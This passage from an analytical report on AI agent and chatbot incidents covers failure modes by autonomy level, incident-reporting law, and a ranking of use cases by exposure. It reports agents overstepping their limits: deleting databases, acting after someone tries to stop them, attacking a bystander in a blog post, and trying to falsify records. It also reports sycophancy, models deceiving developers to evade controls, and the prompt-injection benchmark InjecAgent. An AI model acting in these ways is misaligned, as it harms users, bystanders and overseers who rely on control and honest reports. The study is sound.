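| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
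| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

In records of attacks and accidents, 86% of those involving an assistant report harm, close to the 91% for fully autonomous systems. But attacks and accidents make up only 8% of the assistant records, compared with 56% of the fully autonomous ones. If the assistant records had the same mix of sources as the fully autonomous ones, about 49% of them would report harm.

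Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment across the full catalogue, and the steady rise disappeared. The shares became 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that ask for approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. One plausible reason the mixes differ is that security researchers prefer to test popular assistants from companies that welcome reports of flaws, while an obscure autonomous bot attracts attention only when it does something bad.

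The adjustment does not show that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents do have more accidents, those accidents partly explain why their mix of sources is different, and adjusting for the mix would hide a real effect. The assistant group also includes only seven attacks and accidents. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many systems of each kind were running and what tasks they had.

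### Twelve ways the interaction breaks down

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how failures differ in form. They searched 3,754 records from AIAAIC and AIID and kept 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a deployed system and the people using or encountering it. They define "agent" broadly enough to include ChatGPT, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot.

Of the 695 incidents, 453 were coded as low autonomy, where a person takes part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system leads and the person delegates, approves or watches. The failures were also sorted into 12 modes. One incident can involve several modes, so the mode counts add up to more than 695.

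| Failure mode | Total | Low | High | What changes as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 | Doubt about whether a chat partner is human becomes doubt about whose authority an action carries |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 | A false source in one reply becomes a finished product whose origins nobody can trace |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 | The user misses a whole course of background work instead of one action or setting |
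| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 | Correcting the system during a chat gives way to setting limits beforehand, which may not hold |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 | Excess within one reply becomes unrequested action across accounts and people |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 | An unnoticed error carries over into later steps |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 | The agent finishes a series of actions before anyone can react |
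| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 | The agent keeps acting after someone tries to stop it, instead of just continuing to talk |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 | Someone has to reverse an action instead of correcting a statement |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 | Changes in how the system talks become decisions that depart from its goal |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 | Old permissions lead to new actions as well as disclosures |
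| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 | Emotional reliance extends to reliance on the agent's judgement and actions |

The raw counts make some modes look more typical of low autonomy than they are, because the corpus has almost twice as many low-autonomy incidents as high-autonomy ones. Boundary violations, for example, appear in about 38% of both groups. The mode concerning time available to intervene shows the largest contrast, appearing in 1% of low-autonomy incidents and 22% of high-autonomy ones. Dependency is more common in low-autonomy incidents, at 11% compared with 2%.

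Both differences make sense, since an agent can delete a database in seconds and a user can become emotionally dependent through conversation alone. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts. The incidents they studied date from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so the comparison is partly between old products and new ones.

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy. This is not very surprising, because the researchers built the categories from a mixed set of incidents and revised them until they fitted. The categories are also broad enough to group cases that need different remedies. "No effective repair", for example, covers both a false Microsoft Copilot statement about a journalist that reappeared three days after its removal and a disk partition that Google's Antigravity agent deleted and that was largely unrecoverable.

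The descriptions of what changes are therefore more useful than the finding that no category disappears. Designers can learn from them that high autonomy can harm people who never chose to use the product. In one incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put that person back.

Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure modes is more reliable than the counts.

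### Faults that stay inside companies

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that public collections capture dramatic failures, such as the Replit and OpenClaw deletions, but that nobody gathers the subtler ones companies discover internally. Paul and Nandy's *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) gives a partial view of these subtler failures. It studies 150 incidents in systems built from several connected parts, with 97 from open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports.

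At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The part of the system that handled users' questions kept the old model, so the two sets of numbers no longer matched. The search still returned documents, but many were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user's complaint prompted an investigation.

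No software had crashed, so the usual health checks passed. Paul and Nandy classify 51% of the incidents as this kind of silent degradation. On average, these incidents took 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The study includes only incidents whose cause someone had found, so the true average delay is probably longer.

The faults occurred throughout the systems:

- Searching for documents accounted for 38 incidents.
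- Generating text accounted for 31.
- Using tools accounted for 29.
- Coordinating the parts accounted for 28. In one of these, a system retried a failed step all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges.
- Passing data between parts accounted for 24.

A fault like the broken index could make the shoe shop's chatbot quote the wrong policy for a week, and the resulting complaints would seem to be about unrelated mistakes. One defence is to check that the retrieved documents are relevant before the model uses them, and that the reply agrees with them before the user sees it. In Paul and Nandy's laboratory system, such checks caught 73% of silent degradation.

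The study's company reports come from a small number of organisations, and outsiders cannot check them. One example also doesn't work as described. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between Python and TypeScript programs, and then failed an equality check. Both languages normally store these as the same number, so the check should have passed. The broad finding that bad answers take longer to notice than crashes is still credible. Sidhu and colleagues cite a separate study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

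### What researchers test and study

Security tests cover different failures from the ones in these records. The prompt-injection test *InjecAgent* (2024) pairs each of 17 ordinary user tasks with each of 62 malicious instructions, 30 meant to cause direct harm and 32 meant to steal data. All 1,054 resulting cases are attacks.

However, accidents account for much of the recorded harm. Of the 81 registry records in which a generative system acted and caused actual harm, 34 (42%) involved no adversary. Kumar and colleagues also sort the agent products and components that an attack or failure can involve into 12 kinds, and find that the test covers only three: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

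A good InjecAgent score doesn't show that an agent is safe in general, though this isn't a defect in the benchmark. A test for accidents could give a coding agent a routine job, a password that doesn't work and access to an unrelated token, then check whether the agent stops to ask. According to PocketOS's founder, the company's agent faced roughly that situation.

Published research has a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from five large AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before deployment.

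Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for work on risky areas of use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the company papers mentioned any of these areas. The share of university papers was also low, at 6%, so commercial incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Just six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural risks such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

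These figures are rough. The search matched keywords in titles and abstracts, so it would miss relevant papers that used other words. It excluded the companies' system cards and could not include unpublished work. The review also ended before OpenAI published its study of simulated deployment and before the MIT trial of loneliness became widely known. It is therefore a better account of how the gap arose than of its size in late 2026.

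### The data that would permit a rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. Suppose a database lists 100 accidental deletions by agents that ran unattended and 50 by agents that asked for approval. If the unattended agents ran ten million sessions and the others ran one million, the unattended agents had the lower rate, with one deletion per 100,000 sessions compared with five. Even then, comparing the rates would be misleading if companies required approval mainly for riskier work.

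Usage totals are therefore essential, but three other kinds of information are needed to make the rates useful:

- **Activity logs** would allow investigators to examine a random sample of sessions and find failures that nobody reported. OpenAI did something similar when it counted flagged replies per 100,000.
- **Permissions and settings** would show what an agent could reach and whether it had to ask first. The registry has no usable data on tool access for any of its 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources do not say how safeguards performed.
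- **Outcomes** would show who suffered the harm and whether anyone could undo it. Wang and colleagues note that neither AIAAIC nor AIID records this, or how many actions an agent took after the last human input.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains why investigators also need these details to find causes. The public notices about EchoLeak describe what an attacker could make Copilot do. To learn why Copilot followed the attacker's instructions, an investigator would need the email, the model's intermediate inputs and written reasoning, and a record of changes to Copilot's defences.

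Logs contain private conversations, so keeping them forever would create a privacy risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a limited period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, which may be too short for a harm that takes months to appear. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can arrange for the companies to keep no data.

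Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited samples of privacy-protected logs and giving accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements. This would be more useful than collecting more incident stories from companies, because researchers could choose which sessions to examine. Companies would probably resist without some legal protection, since the logs could be used against them in court.

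### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act has the broader reporting duties. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category based on how a system is used, to be reported. The deadline is two days for an infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for most other cases.

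A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before then. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These could include a death linked to a large company's chatbot, but would not include an invented refund policy or EchoLeak, which has caused no documented harm.

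Few other places have rules this specific. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a reporting deadline and a penalty for missing it. Two of the three come from the EU.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Sidhu and colleagues list a fourth, in which a model deceives its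 developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is the only reporting trigger in either law that clearly applies before anyone is hurt, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify for reporting, because it caused no known death or injury. A report would probably depend on whether the agents' attempts to falsify records met the clause's high threshold.

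A California incident report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The last item could reveal some internal failures, but the list does not include logs, permissions or the number of uses.

EU rules may reveal more about why incidents happen. Ezell and colleagues report that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked companies to reconstruct the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root cause. The AI Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release. But Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the Act nor the code sets a method for analysing the data, and no EU body has to combine the incident reports or publish them.

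California exempts its incident reports from public records requests. Its Office of Emergency Services must start issuing annual, anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Readers will learn something about the incidents that developers reported, but they won't learn how many occur per million uses unless the office gets usage totals from elsewhere.

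## Which uses are most exposed

Incident records lack usage totals, but AI companies and outside researchers have counted some of what people do with chatbots and agents. These counts allow a rough comparison of companionship, health advice, customer service, coding and personal assistance. The ranking depends on which kinds of harm matter most, and several of the numbers needed to calculate it are missing.

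### Four numbers for each use

A use's exposure is the harm it can be expected to produce:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × share of failures not corrected in time × average severity

The first two terms give the number of failures. The third leaves out failures that someone fixes before they do damage, such as a refused refund that a clerk approves the same day. The fourth is how bad the remaining failures are on average.

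Failure rates and usage figures have to use the same unit. If a study reports failures per conversation and a company reports messages, multiplying the two will overstate the number of failures. Severity also needs a common unit. Money works for refunds and lost bookings, but there is no neutral way to assign a monetary value to a death.

None of the five uses has figures for all four measures: volume, failure rate, share of failures corrected in time, and severity. There are rough volumes for health advice, emotional conversations and coding, but not for customer service or personal assistants. Health advice and companionship have failure rates from real conversations, customer service has one city's audit, and personal assistants have only test results. Coding has no rate for destructive actions. The share of failures corrected in time is unknown for all five uses, and the evidence on severity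 is mostly individual bad cases.

### What people bring to chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. A model sorted about 1.1 million sampled messages by topic. Programming made up 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. At the June volume, the last two topics together would come to about 60 million messages a day. The total has probably grown since, as OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than one billion users.

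Health is a larger topic. OpenAI estimates that it accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages and that over 40 million people ask about it each day, according to EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a similar share in independent data. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, they collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and 7.7% of the 202,590 conversations were about health.

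Emotional use looks much bigger in surveys than in message counts. About one in ten US adults say they use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that such use is more common among younger adults. Other surveys, collected in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), report figures from 13% of US teenagers using AI for emotional support to 52% regularly using it for companionship. Differences in question wording probably explain much of that range.

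The surveys and the message counts can both be right. Someone who confides in a chatbot once a month counts fully in a survey but adds almost nothing to the message total. The 1.9% figure is also likely too low, because Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave an age under 18, and their data did not cover companion apps.

Topic labels can hide emotional content too. If a woman asks for help with a resignation letter and mentions that she hasn't slept for weeks, a classifier may file the message under writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a companion paper on the donated chats, reports that conversations combining a personal disclosure with a practical request grew to a fifth or more of use. Role play is similarly ambiguous. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, role play was the most common topic, at 43.3%, followed by mental health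 at 24.3%.

These studies contain little evidence about customer service. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and Codex. It would not include a customer who asks an airline's bot about a fare.

### What agents do

The most detailed figures on agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, and had Claude classify each one from its context. Nearly 50% were for software engineering. Customer service, finance, sales and several other fields each made up a few percent at most.

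Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even at 0.8%, a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions. Most of them will be harmless, such as sending an email that can't be recalled but that somebody wanted to send. But if people were involved in irreversible actions as often as in others, about 2,160 of the 8,000 would have gone ahead with nobody involved. Anthropic does not report how often people were involved in irreversible actions specifically. The true number could be much lower if companies require approval for such actions, or higher if they don't.

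Claude's ratings are also uncertain. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although it can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own software. Estimated involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot.

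The call itself doesn't always show whether an action is reversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deleting data, making payments and sending messages as irreversible, but the deletion at PocketOS would have been reversible if it had been made through Railway's dashboard.

The riskiest groups of calls are the hardest to interpret. One group consisted of attempts to build hidden code for stealing access keys, but Anthropic expects that many such groups were security tests. It also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in the sample were real. The published results leave out any activity that only a few customers engage in, so a rare and dangerous use might not appear.

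Counting tool calls makes coding's share of use look larger than counting tasks would. If each coding task took 50 calls and every other task took five, coding could account for half of all calls but only about 9% of tasks.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can connect to. Software-related tools made up 67% of them and 90% of downloads, an even stronger concentration than Anthropic found. This supports Anthropic's result, but programmers are also the people most likely to download tools from developer sites, and a download does not show that an agent used the tool.

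Stein also found that tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. Personal assistants need this kind of access, so their use may be growing quickly, though nobody has published a count.

### How often they fail and who notices

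Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of ChatGPT's health advice from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. About one in five health conversations were high-risk. When Gemini could also see what users had revealed in earlier chats, about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe became high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because an exercise plan or a fast that suits most people can hurt someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

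A high-risk score does not mean that anyone was injured. A score of 3 means only "somewhat unsafe", no clinician checked the scores, and the participants were crowdworkers who may not resemble other users. Each conversation is also scored by its worst reply, so longer conversations are more likely to fail. This may partly explain why the high-risk rate rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although the increase is still worrying.

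The missing terms matter more than any of these flaws. If each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day had one conversation, a one-in-five rate would mean eight million high-risk conversations a day. One injury per million of those conversations would mean eight injuries a day, and one per 10,000 would mean 800. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients who use chatbots in their own care, so the evidence can't narrow that range.

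Researchers have measured how often milder failures occur in emotional conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a model to check about 38,000 chats in which people asked for advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships, where it gets only one side of the story. Nobody has a comparable rate for the failures alleged in the lawsuits over suicide.

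The figures for the other uses are narrower. New York City's audit covers a single chatbot, and tests of assistants don't show how often a real inbox contains a planted instruction.

Coding mistakes are probably the most likely to be corrected, because programmers can run the code before releasing it. Supervision also changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in more than 40%, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a move towards active monitoring. Monitoring could catch an agent that spends 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

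Health advice is harder to correct because people often can't immediately check it with their own doctor. Seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. That is close to the share expected if conversations were spread evenly through the week, since a clinic that opens 45 hours a week is closed 73% of the time.

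### The five uses side by side

| Use | Volume | Who bears the harm | Does it take an attacker? | Reversibility | Time to detection | Worst documented outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | About 2% of ChatGPT messages, plus companion apps | Mostly the user, sometimes people nearby | No | Dependence may ease; a death is final | Weeks or months | Deaths, with the chatbot's role in dispute | Chat logs in lawsuits, but no court finding on cause |
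| Health advice | Over 5% of ChatGPT messages | The user, or the person they ask about | No | Often reversible, unless care comes too late | Hours to never | Bromide poisoning and three weeks in hospital | Good on unsafe advice, poor on injuries |
| Customer service | No public count | Customers | No for false answers, yes for data theft | A company can repay money but can't recall stolen data | Days to never | Data theft from at least 700 companies through Drift | Good on a few cases, no general rate |
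| Coding | Nearly half of sampled tool calls on Anthropic's API | The company and its customers | No | Depends on backups | Minutes for a deletion, months for insecure code | Loss of PocketOS's live database for about two days | Detailed cases, mostly from the companies involved |
| Personal assistance | No public count | The user, and people the agent deals with | No for accidents, yes for theft | Poor for payments and leaks | Minutes to never | Theft of about $200,000, most of it returned | Many demonstrations, few confirmed losses |

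Some of the worst outcomes are weaker evidence about chatbots than others, because the model played no part in the Drift theft and its role in the deaths is still disputed.

### A rare disaster against a common nuisance

As an invented example, suppose a support bot and a coding agent each handle a million requests. The bot wrongly refuses a £20 refund once in every 50 chats, and the agent deletes a company's live database once in every 100,000 tasks. Half of the failures in each case are not corrected in time, and a lost database costs £100,000 on average.

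Support bot: 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × £20 = £200,000

Coding agent: 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × £100,000 = £500,000

The bot fails 2,000 times as often, but the agent does more harm. Now suppose the hosting company delays every deletion by 48 hours, so that only 10% of the deletions go uncorrected:

Coding agent: 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 × £100,000 = £100,000

The bot now does more harm than the agent, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The ranking changes when the share of deletions that go uncorrected falls below 20%. Anyone ranking real products would need to know whether that share is above or below 20%, and no coding company has published it.

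The totals also don't show how the losses are spread. The bot costs 10,000 customers £20 each, while in the first calculation the agent costs five companies £100,000 each, which might put a small one out of business. Someone who thinks one bankruptcy is worse than thousands of small losses should rate the deletions as more severe than their cost in pounds suggests.

### Three ways to rank them

If severity matters most, companionship comes first because people have died. Doubt about whether chatbots caused those deaths is a reason to give the cases less weight, but unless that doubt is almost total, they are still worse than lost refunds or a weekend without bookings. Health advice comes second because it has led to a documented poisoning, and chatbots have missed emergencies in tests that could be fatal in real use. In the three remaining uses, people have mostly lost money, data and time.

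A ranking by frequency counts every uncorrected failure equally. Health advice probably ranks first, at least among the chatbot uses with any data, because people ask about health more than twice as often as about relationships and personal reflection, and a large share of the answers carry some risk. Coding agents may make more mistakes in total, but tests and reviewers catch many of them. Customer service could rank anywhere because the number of chats is unknown, and with enough chats even a modest error rate might produce more failures than any other use.

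The order changes most if the ranking prioritizes harm to people who never chose to use the system. Coding rises because a deleted database or an insecure page harms a company's customers. Customer service rises because of the Drift theft, and personal assistants rise because they can act against strangers, as an OpenClaw agent did when it attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. Companionship falls because most of the direct harm is to the user, although the killing of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother is an exception.

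Health advice stays high even on this measure, because many people ask on someone else's behalf. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, people did so in one in seven conversations about symptoms and managing conditions on its Copilot chatbot. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease and had no say in whether to trust the answer.

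Health advice is the only use near the top of all three rankings. This conclusion about risk is fairly secure, though better data on injuries could still overturn it. There is weaker support for the popular idea that agents are more dangerous than chatbots. The ranking by harm to bystanders supports it, but the ranking by severity suggests the opposite.

Every ranking also includes serious failures that involved no attacker, such as the suicide cases or the PocketOS deletion. Stopping prompt injection would prevent some thefts by outsiders but not most of these failures.

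The value of early correction doesn't depend on the choice of ranking either. If a deployer halves the share of failures that go uncorrected and the other three terms stay the same, expected harm halves, whatever weight someone gives to a refund, a stranger's privacy or a life.
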